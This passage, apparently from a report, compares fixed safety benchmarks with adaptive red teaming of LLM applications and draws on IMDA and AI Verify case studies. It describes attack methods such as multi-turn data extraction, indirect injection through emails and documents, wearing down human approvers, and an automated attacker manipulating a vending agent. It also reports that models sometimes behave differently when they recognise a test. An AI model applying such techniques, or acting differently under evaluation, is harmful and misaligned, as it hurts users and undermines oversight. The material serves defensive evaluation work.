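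The grid has no prompts for an eleventh technique, or for two of the ten used together. Adding every pair would take another 45 × 20 = 900 prompts, even if order didn't matter. Each cell also contains only one wording, and a different role-play might succeed where the first one failed. Some cells are poor tests because the technique doesn't suit the goal. Goel and colleagues suggest that an attack prompt can confuse a model into giving a harmless response. The bank learns little from such a response about how the model would handle a clearer version of the same attack.

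Multi-turn conversations are a larger gap. IMDA considers fixed prompts less suited to them, so the grid would miss a fraudster who adjusts each question to the previous answer. It would also miss an instruction in an incoming email, unless the testers built a second grid for email.

Rare failures are hard to catch with any fixed set of prompts. IMDA estimates that a tester would need roughly 10,000 prompts per category of risk to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. By the same calculation as for an attacker's repeated attempts, the tester would actually need about 92,000 independent prompts, since 10,000 have only a 63% chance of exposing at least one such failure. IMDA's rule of thumb for a broad topic is 100 to 200 prompts. A set of 200 would have about a 2% chance of exposing such a failure, but it should easily expose one that occurs in 10% of attempts.

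### What publication does to a test

Critics object that publishing a benchmark weakens it. A developer may train a model on the test prompts, deliberately or because they appeared on web pages in the training data. A filter vendor may adjust its product until it blocks the published attacks. A model may also detect the test and respond more carefully than it would to a real user. In all these cases, the score improves more than the application's security.

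Tuning a filter to block known attack templates gives real protection if casual attackers copy their templates from the same places as benchmark authors. But the filter's benchmark score isn't evidence about attacks outside the benchmark, because a filter tuned to the published wording of an override may let through the same request in different words.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (April 2026) describes a follow-up analysis that found an effect on Muse Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. The effect appeared mainly in external evaluations with publicly available materials, and Meta thinks this availability may have contributed. None of the three evaluations concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

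Three evaluations are too few to show that publication was the cause. External tests may also differ from a developer's own in style or realism, and a model could recognise an artificial scenario it had never seen. If so, keeping the prompts secret wouldn't help much, and making them resemble real use would help more. A team that relies on a public benchmark could also read a sample of the responses and look for remarks about being tested. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that it didn't.

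Benchmark makers try to keep test prompts out of training data. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private for this reason. MLCommons has about 24,000 prompts per language for its safety benchmark, of which it publishes 12,000 for practice and reserves 12,000 for the official test. These precautions don't show how much publication has inflated any particular score, but a split set offers a way to find out. If the two halves are equally hard and a model does much better on the public one, its developer has probably fitted it to the published prompts.

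Secrecy has been less consistent for the jailbreak benchmark. Version 0.5 took its seed prompts from the public practice set but kept the attack techniques secret, and Goel and colleagues plan to use hidden seed prompts in version 1.0. They disclose the techniques privately to the owners of the tested systems, as security researchers do with software flaws, so that the owners can respond before attackers learn the techniques.

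This secrecy makes the benchmark hard to check. Goel and colleagues withheld the attacks and didn't name the papers they took them from or the models they tested. Their results show that the choice of techniques has a large effect on the score, yet an outsider can't examine that choice. Maple and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which the families of attack and the rules for selecting them are public but access to the prompts is restricted. An auditor could then see what the test covers without receiving a working attack.

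Some benchmarks are available only on request, and IMDA notes that PINT is one of them. This lets researchers and companies inspect the prompts while making them less likely to spread across the web. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, and each new recipient increases the risk of a leak. A small company without contacts in the field may also find it harder to get access, although it has the most to gain from a ready-made test.

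Benchmark makers can also replace old attacks with new ones. MLCommons plans regular updates after version 1.0, and Gray Swan draws the attacks for its tests from public red teaming competitions. Replacing attacks makes memorised prompts less useful, but it also makes scores from different years harder to compare, because a lower score may only mean that the new attacks are stronger, not that the system is less secure. Testers can check which explanation is right by running the old and new versions on the same system, though this requires an extra round of testing.

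A company that tests its own application can keep prompts hidden more easily, since it doesn't have to publish any. The bank could show its developers only the prompts that combine seven of the ten techniques with fifteen of the twenty goals, which would give them 105 prompts to work with and leave 95 for the final test. Holding back 95 prompts at random would be less useful, because the developers would almost certainly have seen every technique and every goal in some combination. Once the developers have studied the failures in the final test, those prompts are no longer hidden, and the testers need to write new ones for the next release.

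## The case for adaptive red teaming as the real test

Hiding test prompts keeps developers from tuning an application to them, but attackers can still study the application's safeguards before choosing how to attack. A fixed test doesn't reproduce this, because its attacks are chosen before the safeguards, and the developer may already have seen similar ones. Security researchers, CAISI and the red teams at several AI companies therefore put more trust in tests that adapt the attacks to the defence.

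### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, take this argument from older branches of computer security. Cryptographers trust a cipher only if it withstands attackers who know its design and have plenty of computing power. Researchers protecting image classifiers learned a similar lesson when simple variants of known attacks kept breaking defences from leading conferences. Yet many developers of LLM defences test them on a fixed set of prompts that worked on earlier models. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

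OpenAI has compared old and new attacks on the same scenarios. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that the company trained to attack its other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted all the recorded human attacks from a 2025 injection competition. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for those scenarios, some succeeded, though in fewer than 4% of attempts. Even that rate may be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

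CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that leading models increasingly withstand known static attacks, so fixed tests reveal less about them. CAISI values public competitions, such as those Gray Swan runs, because participants search for new attacks, as real adversaries do.

Supporters of adaptive testing disagree about how strong the simulated attacker should be. Nasr and colleagues assume large resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all. Microsoft's AI red team thinks the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. By that standard, a defence that an expert can break in three weeks may be good enough for a restaurant's booking assistant, but probably not for a bank.

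### Running an exercise

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains the methods of Microsoft's red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. The team starts with a harm an application could cause and works backward to how someone could bring it about. For the bank assistant described earlier, it might start with a client's transactions reaching a stranger, then trace possible routes through the chat window, the inbox and the record lookup. The team describes each case by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor may intend no harm; in one operation, the testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.

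The scope also depends on what the model can do. A small model that can't read a certain encoding won't obey instructions written in it, so testing that technique would waste time.

IMDA suggests choosing testers from among subject experts, AI specialists and the application's intended users. The bank might hire a fraud investigator who knows what a scammer needs and an AI specialist who knows how to make a model produce it. It could also include a clerk who knows which drafts colleagues send without checking. A hostile test needs more technical people than an open-ended one, which benefits from a wider mix. Testers' age, language and seniority also matter. IMDA expects junior testers to make more creative attempts and senior ones to think more about the whole system.

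The testers then need written rules covering which accounts and data they may touch, what they must not do, how long they have and what counts as success. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 manual exercises and automated methods, in which the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

The log should record the application's version and every prompt, response and tool call, including those from failed attacks. Otherwise the developers may be unable to reproduce a finding or tell whether they have fixed it. Testers should also repeat an attack that worked, since the next response may differ. When Microsoft's team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it sent each prompt 50 times.

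For scoring, IMDA lists the share of acceptable responses, the share of refusals and the number of turns before an unsafe response, which gives some idea of how persistent an attacker would have to be. IMDA prefers a simple scale, such as harmful or harmless, because people apply detailed scales inconsistently. Red teamers can score their own attempts, but an independent scorer is probably better when the red teamers earn money for each success.

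Some testers will read or provoke disturbing material. IMDA recommends limiting their exposure and setting up support networks, and Microsoft lets its testers step away when they need to. Automation reduces exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody still has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues used models to write the attacks and score the responses, but they still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.

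### What Microsoft's testers learned

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as methods that require access to a model's internal calculations. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when asked in text, but often complied when the testers put the instructions on an image. The team recommends trying simple attacks first because real attackers are more likely to use them.

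The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a product. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the application write a script that called those functions and extracted private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed most of this attack. Another product had an ordinary software flaw, an outdated video component that let an attacker reach internal resources through a malicious file.

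Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking because a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. When models became more persuasive, the team connected one to speech software and showed that it could run phone scams automatically, a possibility that no existing dataset would have revealed. The team also advises repeated rounds of attack and repair, since a repair may introduce a new weakness.

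Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of attacks on deployed agents and adds seven categories of failure. They include malicious plug-ins, agents that claim false authority when they communicate with other agents, and on-screen text that only the agent detects. In another, an attacker plants information early in a session to bias the agent's later decisions.

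Human approval was the weakness the testers exploited most consistently. They tired reviewers out with frequent requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to check. The clerk who approves the bank assistant's drafts could be vulnerable to both. Testers also learned a lot about an agent's tools by asking it, then used the answers to plan further attacks. Microsoft concludes that model tests alone won't reveal several of these failures. But it uses only phrases such as "very high frequency" to describe how often they occurred, so outsiders can't estimate a rate from the findings.

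Microsoft can't test everything by hand. The company completed nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Not every review necessarily involved red teaming, but the number indicates the demand. Bullwinkel and colleagues had already found fully manual testing impractical at a smaller scale, and built an open-source toolkit, PyRIT, to automate parts of it.

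### How an automated attacker works

An automated red teamer starts with a goal, such as getting an agent to send a file to an outside address. It then repeats the loop of attack, response and score until the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

GPT-Red's threat model lets it edit a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few ordinary files, but not the tool itself or the user's instructions to the agent. Automatic checks reject attempts that break these rules. During training, GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid success, while the models it attacked earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. GPT-Red often had access to the probability the target assigned to each word of its response. Most outside attackers don't have this information, so GPT-Red's results may overstate what they could do.

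A larger query budget generally produces more successes, but the kind of attempt also matters. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that saw the result of each attempt before making the next. The second attacker succeeded more often with the same number of queries, and its advantage grew as the number increased. A budget of "500 queries" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester also states what the attacker learned from each one.

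**The judge.** An automated attacker keeps whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. Suppose that a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as successes, independently each time. An attacker that makes 100 attempts and never succeeds still has a

$$1-0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

chance of reporting at least one success. Training makes the problem worse, because the attacker may learn to produce text that fools the judge. Wallace and colleagues had to exclude prompts that already contained forbidden material and merely asked for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. A judge can err in the other direction too. Wei and colleagues found that rules based on particular words missed failures that a comparison of meanings caught.

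Many red-teaming programs rewrite a list of seed prompts. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoRed* that the rewritten prompts tended to stay close in meaning to the seeds. Their program starts from descriptions of imaginary people instead, and its prompts were more varied. They also report much higher success rates than for "human red teaming", but the human prompts came from published datasets. Nobody was revising those prompts against the models under test, so the result is weak evidence about live testers.

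The same attacking model can succeed more or less often depending on its instructions. Feffer and colleagues wrote 45 versions of the instructions for one attacking model and collected about 20,800 usable results from five targets. The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions explicitly defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Both comparisons rest on only five original templates, so other differences between the templates may explain them. Feffer and colleagues did control which type of harm each version named, and this affected success nearly as much as the choice of target. A typical change of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target.

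### People against automated attackers

Several studies have compared human and automated red teaming. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people try to break LLM applications. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which summarises work by Wallace and colleagues, compares GPT-Red with human competitors. Wei and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues also compared the two approaches.

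| Study | Measure | People | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | Share of challenges that users solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Wei and colleagues | Confirmed failures found with the same number of queries | 12 | 47 |
| OpenAI | Success on scenarios from an injection competition | 13% | 84% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Success on 29 shared scenarios | 100% together, 75% for the best individual | 69% |

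The Crucible result may have more to do with persistence than with automation. Automated sessions contained 472.5 attempts on average, and manual ones 8. Mulla and colleagues also used the number of requests to decide which sessions were automated, so a persistent user was more likely to be counted as automated. Successful manual sessions were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, but that may be because few users would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in a couple of minutes.

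Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the attack strategy and use programs to try variations of it. Their figures don't clearly support this, since users who combined the two methods solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only programs solved 76.9%. But users may have combined methods mainly on the harder challenges, so the recommendation could still be right.

Wei and colleagues tested one fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, for six types of failure they had chosen in advance. With the same number of queries, known attack templates found 18 failures and human experts found 12, so skilled people do not always find more than a fixed list does.

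OpenAI's result shows that attacks work better when the attacker can test them on the target first. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI hadn't trained specially for red teaming, did about as well as the people when it had to write one attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test its attacks first. GPT-Red did better still, but it needed about as much computing power as a major stage of training for one of OpenAI's main models. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so a bank can't use it.

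The comparison by Nasr and colleagues is the most favourable to people, but it sets hundreds of participants against a single run of a program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the program beat two of them. Nasr and colleagues warn that the number of attempts is a poor measure of cost, because people write prompts slowly and a program can send hundreds cheaply. A company would probably learn more by comparing the money spent per serious finding.

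Programs can now carry out targeted attacks on real products. OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. It had practised on a simulation that closely matched the real agent. An outside attacker would have to build such a simulation or practise on the live machine, where the owner might notice.

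In all these comparisons, somebody had already chosen what the attacker should look for. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that red teaming of GPT-4o's speech features unexpectedly showed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A program with a judge for forbidden requests would not have been designed to detect this.

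Programs have also tended to find less varied attacks. This matters because a developer who fixes one weakness that a program has exploited 500 times is still exposed to weaknesses the program missed. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* described earlier automated attackers as repeating known strategies or producing new ones that didn't work. In early trials by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained against one model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many models at once produced more variety. *AutoPI* (2026) recommends measuring variety by counting how many distinct ways of building an injection work for the attacker.

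### Repeatability, coverage and red teaming for show

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential criticism of red teaming. They found little agreement on what it meant or how to do it, and thought that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". A company could have some experts test its product for an afternoon and then announce that it had passed. They didn't reject red teaming, and offered a list of questions for organisers to answer about each exercise.

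In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues note that two red-teaming exercises could still test the same system for the same harm under almost entirely different instructions. Some published reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

Results also depend heavily on who does the testing. On Crucible, 41.1% of users never solved a single challenge. A company that hired one of them might receive a clean report on a weak application. This problem mainly affects exercises that find nothing. If a tester extracts the planted client record and others can reproduce the attack, the weakness is real, no matter how the company chose the tester.

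Supporters reply that organisers can report how much effort went into the attack. "Two specialists made 300 attempts over four days and got no client data" is much more useful than "our red team found no leaks". The result still doesn't prove that the true success rate is below 1%. If the attempts had been a random sample, 300 failures would suggest that, but the specialists chose them, and a better specialist might have chosen others.

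Held-out tasks, which developers keep out of training, test whether a model can resist attacks unlike those it was trained on. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, the model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on indirect attacks, using types of task and strong attacks that they had kept out of training. It failed on between 11% and just under half of these. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the held-out attacks were indirect and the researchers had selected some of them for their strength. Even so, publishing only the first figure would give a misleading impression of the model's security.

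A published protocol lets another team repeat the procedure, but they may not get the same findings. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to disclose the instructions, or at least describe them along thirteen dimensions if the exact text could help attackers. The dimensions include the type of harm, the testers' expertise and the limits on time and queries. Two exercises with similar descriptions would be easier to compare, but a difference in results could still come from the testers.

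None of these measures fully answers the objection about coverage. Wei and colleagues require their program to find failures in every category, and *AutoPI* counts distinct techniques, but both depend on someone's list of what to count. Feffer and colleagues point out that an exercise can't show the absence of harms that its instructions didn't mention.

The charge that red teaming is done for show is easier to check, because an outsider can ask what changed afterward. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave it more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, some found by hand and others with automated attacks. OpenAI says it responded by fixing parts of its products, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. This is the company's own account, but it is specific enough for the institute to dispute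 if it is wrong. A bank that pays for red teaming could ask its supplier for a similar record of each finding, how it was fixed and whether the fix withstood a second attack.

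## The case for combining both around the application

A supplier's record of successful attacks can become a new fixed test, and benchmark results can help red teamers identify safeguards that look weak. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation recommend using the two methods together and choosing what goes into each based on the application's risks.

Red teaming can find attacks that a benchmark lacks, but it may miss known ones that a benchmark includes. Combining them doesn't help much if neither covers the failures that matter for the application. For a bank's application, a public set of jailbreaks has no prompts about a particular client's transactions, and red teamers asked to look for hate speech may never try to extract them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which draws on tests of several chatbots, similarly criticises safety benchmarks, most of which assess foundation models. It proposes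 that each organisation draw up its own list of risks and test the finished application against it.

IMDA accepts a single method in some cases. A well-designed benchmark may be enough for an application whose risks are easy to foresee, and an organisation that lacks the resources to build a benchmark can use red teaming instead. Combining the two matters most where rare failures are likely and would do serious harm.

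### Choosing the risks and writing the tests

The organisation starts by deciding which harmful results matter. It can rate each risk on a general list of AI risks, or ask the people who run and depend on the application what they fear most. IMDA considers the general list more reassuring when the stakes are high, and asking people directly usually faster. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, identified the risk that someone would manipulate the software into reporting zero emissions. A public benchmark is unlikely to test for that.

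In an example about a medical chatbot, IMDA suggests that adversarial prompts could be less of a concern because only staff use it. This reasoning is weaker for an application that reads outside documents, since a referral letter can contain an indirect injection even if every user is honest. IMDA also recommends a small set of simple tests for internal applications.

The testers then run the parts of the public benchmarks that fit the application. For the bank assistant, they might send known direct attacks through the chat window and put some of BIPIA's planted instructions in incoming emails. They should begin with a small sample, in case the judge or the connection is faulty. They should also warn whoever runs the servers. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) reports that, in that test, nobody had anticipated how a large volume of prompts would affect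 the defences against denial-of-service attacks.

IMDA's toolkit Moonshot, which the AI Verify Foundation now develops, can run both benchmarks and red teaming. Its judge for MLCommons' safety benchmark is LlamaGuard-2-8B, which missed fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives the developers considered. Users can substitute another judge to measure something else, such as how often the application refuses. The bank still has to write its own attack goals.

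Those goals form the core of a custom benchmark. For data leakage, IMDA recommends that most prompts ask for specific information the application can access, such as the telephone number of a named client. A general request for "a credit card number" may only lead the application to invent one. The testers can then combine their goals with public attack techniques in the grid described earlier.

Indirect attacks take more preparation. The testers list every outside source the application reads, plant instructions in a few harmless-looking documents, and make ordinary requests that cause the application to open them. If they can't reproduce the whole route from document to model, they can insert the planted text where the model would have received it, which is easier but skips the retrieval step.

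The prompts should also arrive in the form that the application expects. The AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust* describes a test of software that the engineering group ST Engineering built to analyse news and other media. The testing firm AIDX embedded both its standard safety prompts and its attacks in neutral news transcripts. A custom benchmark may also need a custom judge. The standard definitions of harm didn't suit this software, because analysts needed to know whether it exaggerated a threat, played it down or took a side. ST Engineering therefore defined these failures, and AIDX set up the judge to detect them.

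### Turning successful attacks into repeatable tests

Red teamers can start from the weak points that the fixed tests find in the application, but they should also have time to try things that nobody planned. The order can also be reversed. For the property company City Developments, the consultancy Knovel Engineering began with unscripted chats and used what it found to write its test cases.

The resulting case study, *CityInsights*, shows how much a tester may need to save to repeat an attack. CityInsights is a chatbot that gives managers business data, and each account can see only certain subjects. Knovel tested seven accounts against four subjects. The chatbot generally blocked direct attempts to get forbidden data, and it refused an indirect question at the start of a new conversation. But it answered the same question when Knovel asked it after several legitimate requests. The attack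 needed both a long conversation and an indirect question.

A test containing only the final question would have passed, even though the weakness remained. The saved test needs the whole conversation, the account's permissions, and the data the account shouldn't receive. For an indirect attack, the testers also need to save the planted document and the ordinary request that caused the application to read it.

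One successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but not how often it can be exploited. Testers can estimate this by trying variants of the attack, written by hand or generated by a model. Suppose a red teamer has found an email that makes the bank assistant put a client's transactions in a draft reply. The testers write 40 versions with different senders, wording and length, and send each one five times. If 50 of the 200 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 25% for this kind of email, though not for the assistant as a whole.

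The distribution of successes across the versions also matters. If ten versions work every time and the other thirty never work, the ten probably share a feature that the developers can look for. If the 50 successes are spread thinly over all 40 versions, the outcome probably depends more on chance, and a filter that looks for particular wording is unlikely to help.

Someone should read the generated variants before running them. The AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* describes how AIDX tested a public health chatbot with about 500 benchmark cases and 700 generated ones. AIDX found that the synthetic attacks often didn't resemble what real users write. This matters much more for attacks meant to pass as ordinary requests than for attacks meant to look strange.

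The testers can add the original attack and some of its variants to the custom benchmark, and keep others hidden from the developers. They also need to include legitimate requests that resemble the attacks. After City Developments fixed its chatbot, Knovel confirmed in a second round that the forbidden data no longer leaked. But the chatbot had also started refusing to explain how it reached its answers, which it had done properly before. *CityInsights* recommends a permanent set of tests that checks for both problems before launch.

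### CheckMate

The fullest public account of a combined test is of CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspicious messages. A user forwards a text, image, screenshot or link, and an AI agent investigates by searching the web, visiting pages or scanning URLs for malware. The agent writes a report, which the service condenses into a short note for the user. CheckMate had checked more than 5,800 submissions when the British firm Advai tested it in 2025 as part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot.

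The AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* sets out the threat model. The most distinctive attacker is a scammer who wants CheckMate to pass a fraudulent message as genuine. The scammer has to deceive both the agent and the person who receives the message. An obvious command to the agent might work but would make the recipient suspicious, so the scammer needs small changes that a person won't notice. Because anyone can send messages to the service, a scammer could probably also test versions on it first.

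Advai also tested for attacks meant to make the service generate harmful content and attacks meant to stop it from responding, for example by making the agent use up its resources. Advai sent text, images and captioned images separately, because models of this kind process words and pictures through different components. The work had three stages.

| Stage | Material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 300 prompts from PINT, 100 from BIPIA and 50 internal prompts | To get a first indication of robustness |
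| Human experts | 386 prompts written for the test | To discover how the service could fail |
| Generated variants | 380 prompts, run as 1,112 queries | To estimate how often those failures occur |

Advai took only the injections from PINT and only the web and summarisation cases from BIPIA, both of which are public sets. The experts' prompts included role-play, doctored content and subtle changes to scam messages. A model then imitated the format, tone and content of these prompts while varying the details.

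The evaluation combined several judges. A simple text-matching rule extracted CheckMate's verdict on each message, which made misclassifications easy to count. Classifiers checked for toxic language, another language model checked for disinformation and harmful content, and people reviewed the results.

Advai spent 137 hours, of which 115 (84%) were on human evaluation, 16 on building the process that generated variants and 6 on connecting its systems to CheckMate. If all the human evaluation time went into writing and judging the experts' 386 prompts, each prompt took about 18 minutes. CheckMate's volunteers also gave a significant amount of time, but the case study doesn't include a figure for it.

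Advai concluded that the benchmarks gave a useful first view but weren't a strong indicator of overall robustness. It argued that a benchmark can't reflect how a particular system prompt or review step changes an application's behaviour. CheckMate's task also makes the conclusion plausible. Many public injections tell an assistant to do something forbidden, but to a scam-checker such a command is just another suspicious message to assess, so resisting it is only weak evidence that the service would recognise a carefully altered scam.

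The AI Verify Foundation published no failure rates for any of the three stages, so readers can't tell how far the benchmark results differed from those of the other tests, or whether the benchmarks made CheckMate look stronger or weaker than it was. The rates are missing because, under the pilot's rules, IMDA and the foundation sought no access to test results. IMDA still describes the tailored tests as essential for finding weaknesses unique to CheckMate. That may well be right, but the published evidence is the tester's opinion rather than a measurement.

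Advai found CheckMate resilient to a variety of attacks and gave much of the credit to its design. The service restricted inputs and outputs, reviewed the two separately, involved people in evaluation, and didn't hold extended conversations. In Advai's view, robustness depended on these decisions as well as on the choice of language model. Advai tested the service as a whole rather than each component, so the case study can't show how much any one of them helped.

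Knowing the design also made the testers more effective, as Advai refined its attacks once it understood how each step of the agent's work passed to the next. The AI Verify Foundation gives this as a reason to look inside an application when testing it. The same knowledge would help a scammer, so CheckMate has to weigh the public trust it builds by being open about how it works against the risk of making attacks easier.

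The AI Verify Foundation gives this as a reason to look inside an application when testing it. The same knowledge would help a scammer, so CheckMate has to weigh the public trust it builds by being open about how it works against the risk of making attacks easier.

### Fourtitude and Changi Airport

Two other pilot cases each focused on a different part of the combination. Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots to companies and government agencies in Southeast Asia, worried that a model trained overseas might mishandle questions about race, religion and culture in Malaysia. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot*, Fourtitude wrote 68 seed questions on 34 sensitive topics, and AIDX applied ten attack techniques to them to produce 680 adversarial prompts.

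AIDX called this red teaming, but its grid of prepared prompts is closer to a custom benchmark. The test's strength was the local knowledge in the seed questions, which AIDX would have struggled to supply on its own. AIDX also ran the same cases on the underlying model to see how much protection the application added. The published chart uses disguised results, so it shows how to make the comparison but not what AIDX found.

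Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in and transport. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* describes how the testing firm PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot with an automated tool that revised its prompts based on the chatbot's answers. The tool sent about 27,000 prompts, and a model scored each response from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information. PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a success and reported the average number of steps needed to achieve one, which gives a rough indication of the attacker's effort.

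PRISM Eval's attacks on AskMax were adaptive, but the six categories of harm came from its standard list and included hate, violence and illegal activities. Someone who wanted AskMax to send travellers to one particular fraudulent website would have a much narrower goal. PRISM Eval acknowledged that its tool was largely intended for models, and that a complete chatbot with filters needed more techniques specific to its context. Fourtitude's test had local goals but lacked the adaptive attacks used on AskMax.

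A second firm, Guardrails AI, tested AskMax with about 100 simulated conversations on each topic. The conversations resembled normal use rather than attacks, and the firm checked them for invented facts, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. It changed its priorities partway through after seeing recurring patterns, which would have been harder with a fixed test.

### What other testers chose and found

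Of the pilot's 17 applications, the AI Verify Foundation counted ten tested with simulation, nine with data written for or taken from the application, seven with adversarial red teaming and five with benchmarks. That is 31 uses in total, or nearly two methods per application on average.

The figures show that combining methods was common, but they are weak evidence that it works better. Most deployers were worried about inaccurate answers, and a public benchmark can't check answers that come from a company's own documents. Benchmarks might have been more popular if every tester had concentrated on attacks. The labels are also used loosely, as Fourtitude's "red teaming" shows. A more useful figure may be that 13 of the 17 had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, which custom tests depend on.

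The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Siew (2025), in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*, reported that the sandbox would cover agents, data leakage and prompt injection. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The 30 probably include the pilot's 17, because the latest group had 13.

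One of the 13 was the Kasikornbank staff assistant that named specific securities when testers asked about the stock market. *Jingjai* reports that Vulcan combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and 4 forms of language to make 1,276 test cases. The forms were English, Thai, a mixture of the two, and Thai in the Roman alphabet, which employees use informally. Vulcan repeated attacks in separate sessions to catch failures that didn't happen every time.

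Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but Vulcan found that the assistant hadn't understood some of them. A team that looked only at the scores could have concluded that this was the safest language. In one Romanised Thai test, the assistant understood a question about its internal workings and began to describe how it retrieved information. Vulcan had checked beforehand that the assistant had basic proficiency in all four forms, so a short language check evidently isn't enough. Testers also need to read a sample of the failed attacks to see whether the application refused them or misunderstood them.

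IMDA reports that Vulcan's earlier test of the manufacturer's chatbot found safeguards that worked in English but failed in Chinese. Together, these cases support testing in every language users write in. But a better score in one language may not result from better safeguards.

### Cost, commercial interests and comparability

Critics can reasonably object that this combined testing is too expensive for a small organisation. Many of the pilot's tests took the deployer and tester a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and some of the published cases took much more.

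| Application | Tester's time | Deployer's time |
|---|---|---|
| CheckMate | 137 hours | Significant, but not quantified |
| AskMax, adversarial test only | About 50 hours | About 50 hours, plus about a week for the chatbot's developer |
| CityInsights, two rounds | About 240 hours | About 50 hours |
| AGILTrust | 29 days | 18 days |

Most of the expense appears to be skilled work rather than computing. For the public health chatbot, the AI Verify Foundation estimated a day's cloud computing at $220.80, while the whole test took about four weeks. In the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance*, PRISM Eval itself complains about the cost and complexity of testing, and wants smaller businesses to have access to the technology.

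IMDA suggests running part of a benchmark when a full one is too expensive, and repeating only selected prompts, such as those that came close to producing a failure. Moonshot is free, and reusing saved attacks makes the next round cheaper. These are persuasive answers to concerns about the cost of later rounds, but in the first round somebody still has to choose the goals and look for new attacks. A small company could start with ten goals, some public templates and a few days of red teaming. This would leave large gaps, but it would test for the results the company fears most.

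The testers also have commercial interests. Vulcan sells attack testing, custom safeguards and monitoring, and its report on the Kasikornbank assistant recommends independent testing, stronger controls and closer monitoring. Advai specialises in testing, so it benefits if customers believe free benchmarks aren't enough. But a tester may also hesitate to embarrass a customer who could hire it again. In the sandbox, deployers choose their testers through commercial discussions. Ten of the pilot's testers used proprietary platforms, and some were reluctant to publish their methods.

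IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation aren't neutral about this market either, since the Foundation lists growing it as one of the sandbox's objectives. None of this makes the findings false, and Vulcan published translations of two prompts and parts of the responses, which readers can assess. The general claim that tailored tests work better deserves more caution when the source publishes no rates and sells those tests.

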